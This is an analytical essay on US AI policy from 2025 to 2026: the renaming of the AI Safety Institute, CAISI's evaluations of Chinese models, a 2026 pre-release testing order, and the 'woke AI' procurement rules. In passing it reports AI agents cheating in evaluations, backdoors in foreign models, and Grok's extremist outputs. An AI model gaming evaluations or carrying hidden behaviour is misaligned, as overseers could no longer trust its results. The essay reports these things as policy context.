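On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had renamed its own institute less than four months earlier. Lutnick kept most of the US institute's work but described its purpose differently. CAISI later evaluated Chinese models and signed testing agreements with more American developers than AISI had. But it lost two directors between April and July 2026, and Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, the power to decide which new models the government should examine before release.

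### The institute under Biden

After Harris's announcement in London, the Commerce Department set up AISI inside NIST. Its staff could test models if the developers agreed, publish guidance, and organise research by a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profit groups. AISI had no power to license a model, delay a release or fine a company.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, in March 2024 she described a plan to reduce the risks of AI models, focusing on watermarks that would help people tell synthetic content from real. She also wanted to work with allied governments so that companies could operate on similar terms in different countries.

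The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI models to test. That November, AISI published results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it and its British counterpart had tested for biological and cyber abilities, among other things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

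AISI was already moving towards national security work before Trump returned to office. In November 2024, it formed a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to study how AI models might help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Republicans disagreed about the institute. Todd Young co-sponsored a bill to establish it in law, while Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the same bill to attack Biden's equity policies. In July 2024 the committee adopted his amendment to stop federal agencies from promoting the idea that AI should be designed to prevent unequal outcomes between groups, but Congress never passed the bill. Cruz's staff later also alleged censorship.

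Neither complaint had much to do with testing whether a model could help someone make nerve agents. But Kelly's interest in synthetic content and Harris's inclusion of misinformation in AI safety gave Cruz some reason to think the institute would go beyond weapons. Cruz also opposed new AI regulation in general, so he could reasonably have worried that a voluntary testing body would become the first stage of a licensing system, such as the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in 2023.

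### New terms for research partners

The institute was vulnerable in early 2025. Kelly left in February, and the administration did not send AISI to the Paris summit. AISI also narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

In March, NIST sent the members of the research consortium a revised agreement. Wired first reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST had also stopped encouraging members to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, and had dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

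The new phrase probably came from Trump's order of 23 January. NIST's officials may simply have copied the president's language to preserve the consortium. But the deletions went beyond what the order required, since Trump had not told agencies to stop using the word "safety", and Vought was still recommending "safe" AI in April.

In December 2024, House Republicans had objected to federal officials taking an interest in what chatbots say about contested subjects. NIST was now asking researchers to examine such answers for a different kind of bias. The effect on research is uncertain because members volunteered their work and could continue it outside the consortium. The revised agreement is good evidence of what NIST wanted to be associated with, but much weaker evidence that anyone stopped studying dangerous models.

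### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick had no personal objection to the word "safety". On 27 May, a week before the announcement, he told an awards ceremony that companies needed somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that "we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* took the remarks from Deadline. On 29 May, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before.

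"Safety" disappeared from the new name within about five days of the announcement. The reason may have been to avoid confusion with the Center for AI Safety, a well-known non-profit in San Francisco. But the final text, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), uses the word only in the institute's old name, which suggests that someone removed it deliberately.

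The statement lists six functions. Most of them resemble something AISI had done or planned:

| | AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Tests of biological and cyber abilities, among others | Tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
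| Guidance | Ways to reduce models' risks, including watermarks | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Foreign models | No comparable programme | Evaluations of their abilities, adoption and security flaws, including backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Other agencies | A joint task force on national security | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
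| Other governments | Common approaches with allies | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Testing for dangerous abilities survived almost intact, but the word "demonstrable" could narrow it. An evaluator can show in a controlled trial that a model helps novices with a chemical procedure. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future system will escape human control, a danger Biden's order had named. Lutnick told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries, although an American model could behave the same way without a foreign government's involvement.

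The list of functions omits the phrase "loss of control", but CAISI's researchers do not seem to have read this as a ban. They have published work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations and, more recently, on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. Both subjects are close to loss of control.

The largest change was in foreign relations. AISI had tried to agree on methods with allied governments, while Lutnick told CAISI to "guard against" their regulations and to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. This made a technical institute partly responsible for trade policy. But scientific cooperation continued. NIST lists joint work by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, as well as guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. That network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI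 Safety Institutes and has also dropped "safety" from its name.

Lutnick also dropped watermarks and fairness without announcing it, and neither appears among the six functions. Perhaps more surprisingly, he did not mention the "ideological bias" that NIST had asked its partners to work on three months earlier.

### The charge of censorship

Lutnick justified the change by claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

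This description of AISI was wrong. The institute had no regulatory power, and both of its agreements with developers were voluntary. Its guidance was not binding either, so Lutnick had no AISI requirements to lift. Trump had already ended the compulsory reporting under Biden's order.

More charitably, Lutnick may have meant Biden's AI policy as a whole, including NIST's guidance on generative AI, which covered misinformation as well as weapons. He may also have been thinking of export controls, which are actual regulations that the Commerce Department justifies on national security grounds. But he gave no example of censorship by the institute.

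The remark is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Lutnick's announcement. He accused his predecessors of using national security as a pretext, but he made national security the main purpose of the renamed centre and promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation emphasised that the "core mission" would continue and credited bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a "pivot between two competing visions", from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie was more accurate about testing for weapons and cyberattacks, but Carvao better described the change in foreign policy and the loss of work on fairness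 and synthetic content.

### Chinese models and American developers

CAISI's first prominent evaluation, in September 2025, covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. NIST announced that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and criticised them for censoring their answers. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation gave the Commerce Secretary material for promoting American products, which was a new use for the institute.

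There is little sign that he dictated the findings. CAISI evaluated a newer model in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the lag at about eight months. That is a short lead for an administration committed to "global AI dominance", and an office meant only to flatter American companies could have reported a vaguer result. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

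Evaluating foreign models serves a safety purpose. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and run them, so American users may be exposed to a hidden flaw even if the developer never signs an agreement with NIST. But comparing national performance does little to establish whether the leading American models, which are usually more capable, are dangerous.

CAISI also kept its access to American models and gained more. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI covering evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total rose from two developers to five. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI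 enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported, though that leaves open how far the tests themselves changed.

One project shows the continuity well. In February 2025, while the institute still had its old name, it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, which appeared in October 2026. The questions are ambiguous because the same method might help a chemist make something useful or harmful. Officials chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to begin with.

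Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use, and were no more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. This is ordinary AI safety research, and it went ahead under a Republican administration with a partner whose former head, Alexandr Wang, had supported Trump.

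### The 2026 order on voluntary testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Officials who had been content with CAISI's voluntary agreements began to consider a more formal review, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

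The process has four steps:

1. National security agencies design classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

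The order places the 30-day review before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that. News reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives objected that this would slow products down.

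Trump used neither "safe" nor "safety" in the order. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making AI follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The difference has practical effects because the classified tests measure only cyber abilities. A model could be very helpful in making a biological weapon and still fall outside the order. CAISI can test for that ability under its own agreements, but Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. He required officials only to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director.

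The concern about control remained elsewhere. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that required the systems agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Congressional Research Service, which quotes the passage, presents the memorandum as a companion to the order.

### Was Trump's approach stricter than Biden's?

Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought so. In a comment quoted in The Week's *AI*, a round-up of opinion, he called Trump's plan more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's. He was writing before Trump signed, when officials were discussing a formal review of new models. The final order was milder. The Atlantic called it "relatively toothless", because most large developers already let the government test their models, and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said it did "the thing that the Biden administration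 was doing". Both remarks appear in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*

On paper, Biden's order required more, because companies had to submit reports, whereas Trump's only invites them to take part and explicitly rules out a compulsory licence. Biden's order also listed more dangers. But Trump's order involves officials more closely in a model's release. It asks companies to hold a model back for a month and gives the government a role in choosing its first users, neither of which Biden's order did.

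The administration soon went much further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad release in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that after what happened to Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as optional.

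The centre is a progressive think tank and strongly opposes Trump, but Conner's argument does not depend on party loyalty. He accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and asks Congress to create a limited power to restrict models, with review by the courts. The Congressional Research Service also describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model. These two cases in one month show that a voluntary system can be coercive when the government running it holds other powers over the companies taking part, though they do not prove that every company now needs permission.

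The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*. Republicans had made the same objections to Biden's order in 2024. Masnick's comparison was therefore wrong about the text Trump signed, but it accurately described what officials did that summer, when they delayed releases that Biden's order would have left to the companies.

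CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House gave no details of the finished procedure, which makes the new system hard for outsiders to judge. Mingyan Liu pointed out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake, because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposed independent assessors and wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order made little use of NIST's long experience in writing public standards.

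### Directors, money and a third name

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, although the appointment had reportedly always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) adds that CAISI was not among the agencies named when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

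Money was short as well. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte considered this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until members could agree on an amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). His bill would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

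After Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at NASA. The list of functions on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "AI" changed to "SI". This second renaming had no visible connection with party disputes over safety, and it shows that a new title can reveal little about an office's work.

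The centre was also undergoing a more serious change than its new name. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

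Some publication continued. On 24 November, just over two weeks after that story, the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do alone. The guidance is useful to other evaluators, but it does not replace publishing the government's findings on particular models, which is what Congress had asked about.

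### Did the new name protect the work?

It is easy to argue that dropping "safety" from the name helped the institute. Under its new name, CAISI more than doubled the number of developers that had agreed to testing, and a committee with a Republican majority voted unanimously to make it permanent. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited its DeepSeek evaluation in a June 2026 letter, *CAISI Letter*, and wrote that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI "will only become more critical". Politicians who had attacked Biden's order in 2024 might have found it harder to praise the institute under its Biden-era name.

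But the order of events weakens this case. The institute escaped the cuts of early 2025 under its old name, and it already had supporters in both parties and among the large AI companies. The strongest evidence is the draft that Axios described, which kept the word "safety" and largely the same responsibilities, so officials had been willing to keep the work without dropping the word. Someone may have insisted on dropping it in the last few days, and the work might have suffered if Lutnick had refused, but there is no evidence of such a bargain. The new name probably made it easier for Republicans who were already inclined to support the institute to do so.

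The renaming did not protect the institute in the disputes of 2026, which were about people and control. Burns lost his post because of a company he was associated with, ten months after the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name. Trump gave the NSA the leading role in pre-release testing even though his own administration had chosen the name CAISI and the institute had recent agreements with five developers.

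The work that ended or shrank under Trump was mostly on fairness, synthetic content and common rules with allies. Republicans had objected to some of this work, so a new name alone would not have satisfied them. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers continued and reached more companies, but public access to the results became less certain. That was more serious than the loss of the word "safety" from the institute's name, because an evaluation that only officials can read does little to help anyone else check the developer or the government.

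## The order on "woke AI" of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". His January order had called for AI "free from ideological bias" without defining the phrase. The July order explained what he meant and made it a condition of federal contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Associated Press called this the government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

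White House AI advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan designed the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks told reporters which ideology they had in mind: "Really DEI is the main one."

### What Trump ordered

In the opening section, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump called DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies built into AI models. In AI, he wrote, the term includes:

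- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how a model represents race or sex in its outputs;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating by race or sex.

Almost anyone would call a model faulty if it distorted facts or discriminated, but the concepts listed in the order, such as systemic racism, are ideas rather than errors. Trump did not say whether a model "incorporates" such a concept by explaining it or only by assuming that it is true.

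Trump gave three examples of biased models and named no companies. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures, an obvious reference to Gemini. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third had said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three errors lean left, and in a Lawfare article, *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, Rozenshtein (2025) noted that Trump had left out Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

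Trump also adopted the language of AI safety, writing that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". Harris had stretched the word "existential" beyond threats to humanity's survival, and Trump applied it to the politics of chatbots. He declared that promoting "trustworthy AI" was American policy, citing his 2020 order. The administration was evidently still willing to use this vocabulary for dangers it wanted to fight.

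Trump told agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

1. Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

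Vendors could meet the demand for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as evaluations, specifications and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Trump told OMB to allow for technical limitations, let vendors take different approaches and, where practicable, avoid making them reveal model weights.

Rozenshtein thinks this is easy to meet, because a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle just by publishing documents. The wording may not allow that in every case. Disclosure clearly addresses the objection to hidden judgments, but a company that openly tuned its model to favour DEI might still break the rule against manipulating answers. The disclosure option also does not apply to the truth-seeking principle.

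Every new contract had to require compliance. A vendor that broke the terms, failed to fix the problem within a reasonable period and lost the contract would have to pay the cost of taking the model out of service. Trump set no limit on that cost. He told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market.

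### The AI Action Plan

The administration published an AI Action Plan on the same day. Sacks wrote it with Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. In a section on free speech, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

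CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's 2024 companion guidance on generative AI does, so the three officials may have confused the two documents. More than a year later, the web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still described the revision as in progress.

Elsewhere in the plan, the same officials supported much of what safety researchers wanted. They wrote that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. They proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), control and resistance to deliberate attacks. They wanted CAISI to hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year and to test frontier models, with developers' help,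 for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

These were proposals, as CSET stressed, and some needed money or further action. They are still evidence that the administration had not rejected AI safety as a whole. Trump's officials supported testing AI for dangerous abilities, as Biden had, but tried to remove references to DEI and misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk.

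### Guidance for agencies

OMB issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles almost word for word but dropped "such as DEI", so its version named no ideology.

Agencies had to obtain four things from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of its training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. If the planned use called for more scrutiny, an agency could also ask about system prompts, content filters, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a non-federal government. Read literally, that last category would include changes made to comply with state law.

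An agency could also request the results of tests for political bias, including tests that use "prompt pairs". In these, an evaluator gives a model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as a case for and a case against gun control, and compares the quality and tone of the answers and how often the model refuses. Nancy Mace, a Republican, had feared that Biden's order might make developers hand over such data. The Republican administration was now inviting agencies to request it, though only from companies that wanted to sell to them.

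Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a problem. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They were to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

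*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because of the government's size as a buyer. This is debatable, since Biden's reporting duty had applied to companies whether or not they sold to the government. The firm also calls the guidance "relatively limited", because it required information and did not ban any particular model.

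### What changed in contracts

The Energy Department went further than asking for documents. On 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline, it published a mandatory contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule. If a contractor does not fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract. The clause does not mention decommissioning costs.

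The department also requires tests for "demographic" bias and a review of civil-rights implications before it seeks bids. An order against DEI thus led to a contract clause requiring vendors to look for unequal treatment of demographic groups, much as Biden's officials had wanted. The department temporarily excluded its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the principles to research.

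The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies use. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and would have let GSA test models for "unsolicited ideological content" with benchmarks that it did not have to disclose. The draft also would have prohibited models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies. After companies objected, GSA asked for comments on a second draft in June.

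The new draft removed the reference to DEI and narrowed the government's licence to use a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that many vendors were still unhappy. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called parts of it "irrational". A coalition of contractors wrote that companies in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

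GSA adopted a final version at the end of September. It had given up most of the neutrality requirement, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found:

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No favouring of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favouring of "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
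| Suspending a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays, with no cap or period to cure | Capped, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The clause became mandatory on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause still allows GSA to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors that the government chooses. It thus lists safety beside ideology, much as Biden's definition of red-teaming had listed discriminatory outputs beside dangerous ones.

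Jessica Tillipman, a procurement expert at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when the neutrality language was removed. She thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The General Services Administration (GSA) can still ask for documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists them, and Trump's order remains in force.

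No vendor seems to have lost a contract for breaking the principles. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but in March Hickok (2026) wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had yet to impose any. A coalition that included Hickok's own organisation had complained to OMB about Grok, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its questioning of the Holocaust death toll. The government continued to expand its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform available to more than three million people.

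This is fairly good evidence of selective concern about bias, though xAI signed its 18-month contract in September 2025, before OMB issued the guidance, and Vought told agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Federal agencies received orders in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, but Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links those orders to a dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

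### May the government choose an AI's politics?

The best defence of the order is that it sets terms for what the government buys. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order is probably constitutional for this reason. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that they did not discuss abortion. By the same reasoning, an agency can pay for a chatbot that does not argue for a political cause.

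The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In a later case, the Court held that groups fighting HIV/AIDS did not have to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money, because the government was using the money to control their speech outside the work it funded. Officials also cannot cancel a contract to punish a company for its opinions, a rule the Court applied to a rubbish haulier who had criticised county officials.

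Which precedent fits depends partly on engineering. If a developer can tune one version of a model for the government and another for everyone else, the condition affects only what the government buys. Rozenshtein considers this feasible, though "not trivial", and notes that Trump prohibited only judgments that developers intentionally build in. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that the changes will spread to public products. In its example, a student asking ChatGPT about climate change would probably get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. The changes are most likely to spread this way at a small company that cannot afford to maintain two versions.

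Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the order is itself biased, since it rules out some left-leaning views but no right-leaning ones. "That's inherently a point of view," he said in a story carried by Jewish World Review. Jain is right about section 1, where Trump gives his reasons, but a government can have a point of view about its own tools, so that bias does not by itself make the contract terms unconstitutional. A vendor would have a much stronger case if officials had pressed it to change its public model or punished it for an answer they disliked.

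The Brennan Center fears that if an offensive answer went viral, officials could threaten the developer's contracts, and many companies would give in before a court ruled. It mentions Trump's threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts after he fell out with Elon Musk. Rozenshtein defends the order but has a similar worry. He wrote that its merits depend on the government not using procurement "as a cudgel" against companies it considers too left-wing.

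### Vagueness and measurement

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argues that "ideological bias" is so vague that developers can only guess what officials will accept. It cites Justice Antonin Scalia's warning that vague laws invite arbitrary power. Scalia was writing about a criminal sentencing law, and courts tolerate more vagueness when the government sets conditions on its own spending. Vague terms could still lead a company with a valuable contract to avoid any subject that might annoy an official.

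Brookings cites the case of Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey accused the companies of disregarding "objective historical facts". His letters show that an official can mistake a political judgment for a fact, though he was acting for a state, so they don't show how Washington would apply the order. No measurement could settle the ranking, and under the order's first principle the chatbots' answers should probably have included that caveat.

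Even a fair evaluator would find neutrality hard to measure. Models do not give the same answer every time, so a single embarrassing reply proves little. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 requests to criticise Democrats and 500 to criticise Republicans, and the model refuses 4% of the first group and 2% of the second. Chance could explain the two-point gap, because the margin of error is about 2.1 points. With 5,000 requests of each kind, the margin falls to about 0.7 points and the same gap would be convincing. Someone still has to choose the requests, decide which ones are equivalent and judge how large a gap is acceptable.

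The two principles can also conflict. If one side of a political argument has the facts wrong, an accurate answer will "disadvantage" its viewpoint, which the Energy Department's clause appears to forbid. A model that correctly described the evidence on climate change could fail a crude test that required equal treatment of both sides. Trump gave no rule for such cases.

Rozenshtein accepts that "strong" neutrality is impossible, because the choice of training data and feedback always involves values. But he thinks a model can achieve "weak" neutrality by not volunteering firm positions on contested issues, or at least by telling users when it does. Weak neutrality would be easier to check, and it may be what GSA means by "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what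 GSA's phrase meant. She feared that officials could call any content "ideological" and refuse to work with a company.

There is also disagreement about who should run the tests. Hickok criticised OMB for relying on vendors' own results and wanted independent evaluations, because companies can train their models to do well on familiar benchmarks. GSA's secret tests would make such training harder, but a company that failed one might not know whether the test was fair. In its June draft, GSA offered to explain a finding of non-compliance confidentially before ending a contract. Publishing the method and a sample of the questions, while keeping the other questions secret, would do more to address both problems.

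### The comparison with China

Brookings compared the order to content control in China, where AI must follow the Communist Party's official ideology. The comparison exaggerates Trump's power over companies. China's rules cover chatbots offered to the public, but an American developer that rejects Trump's principles can still sell its model to anyone except federal agencies. Brookings also made the comparison before OMB turned most of the order into requests for documents.

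The comparison with China is better as a warning about method, since officials in both countries decide which ideas count as distortions of the truth. The Action Plan recommended that CAISI test Chinese models for "Communist Party talking points", while Trump's order gave agencies reason to look for forbidden ideas in American ones. Testing Chinese models can expose a foreign government's influence over them, but testing American models could give the American government similar influence if a company knew that a good result would protect its contracts.

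People worried about state control of AI therefore have reasons to support some parts of the order and fear others. A duty to disclose system prompts and ideological tuning could help expose a model secretly built to favour a party, a company or a president. A test by officials is more dangerous when its questions are secret, its terms are vague and the government can suspend the model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that GSA's final clause offers less opportunity for "political weaponization" than the earlier drafts, but still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to "force the hand of a vendor".

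Trump's neutrality principle also restricts developers much more than it restricts the government. It permits partisan judgments that a user requests, and Vought listed customisable system instructions among the controls that agencies might want from vendors. Neither Trump nor Vought prohibited an agency from using those instructions to make a neutral model defend the administration to the public.

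## The attempt to block state AI laws in 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill, three weeks before he signed the "woke AI" order. Ted Cruz, Trump's AI advisers and several of the largest technology companies had wanted the ban. Much of the opposition came from other Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and governors who praised Trump in their letter opposing the ban. Few of them described their cause as "AI safety".

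### A ban with money attached

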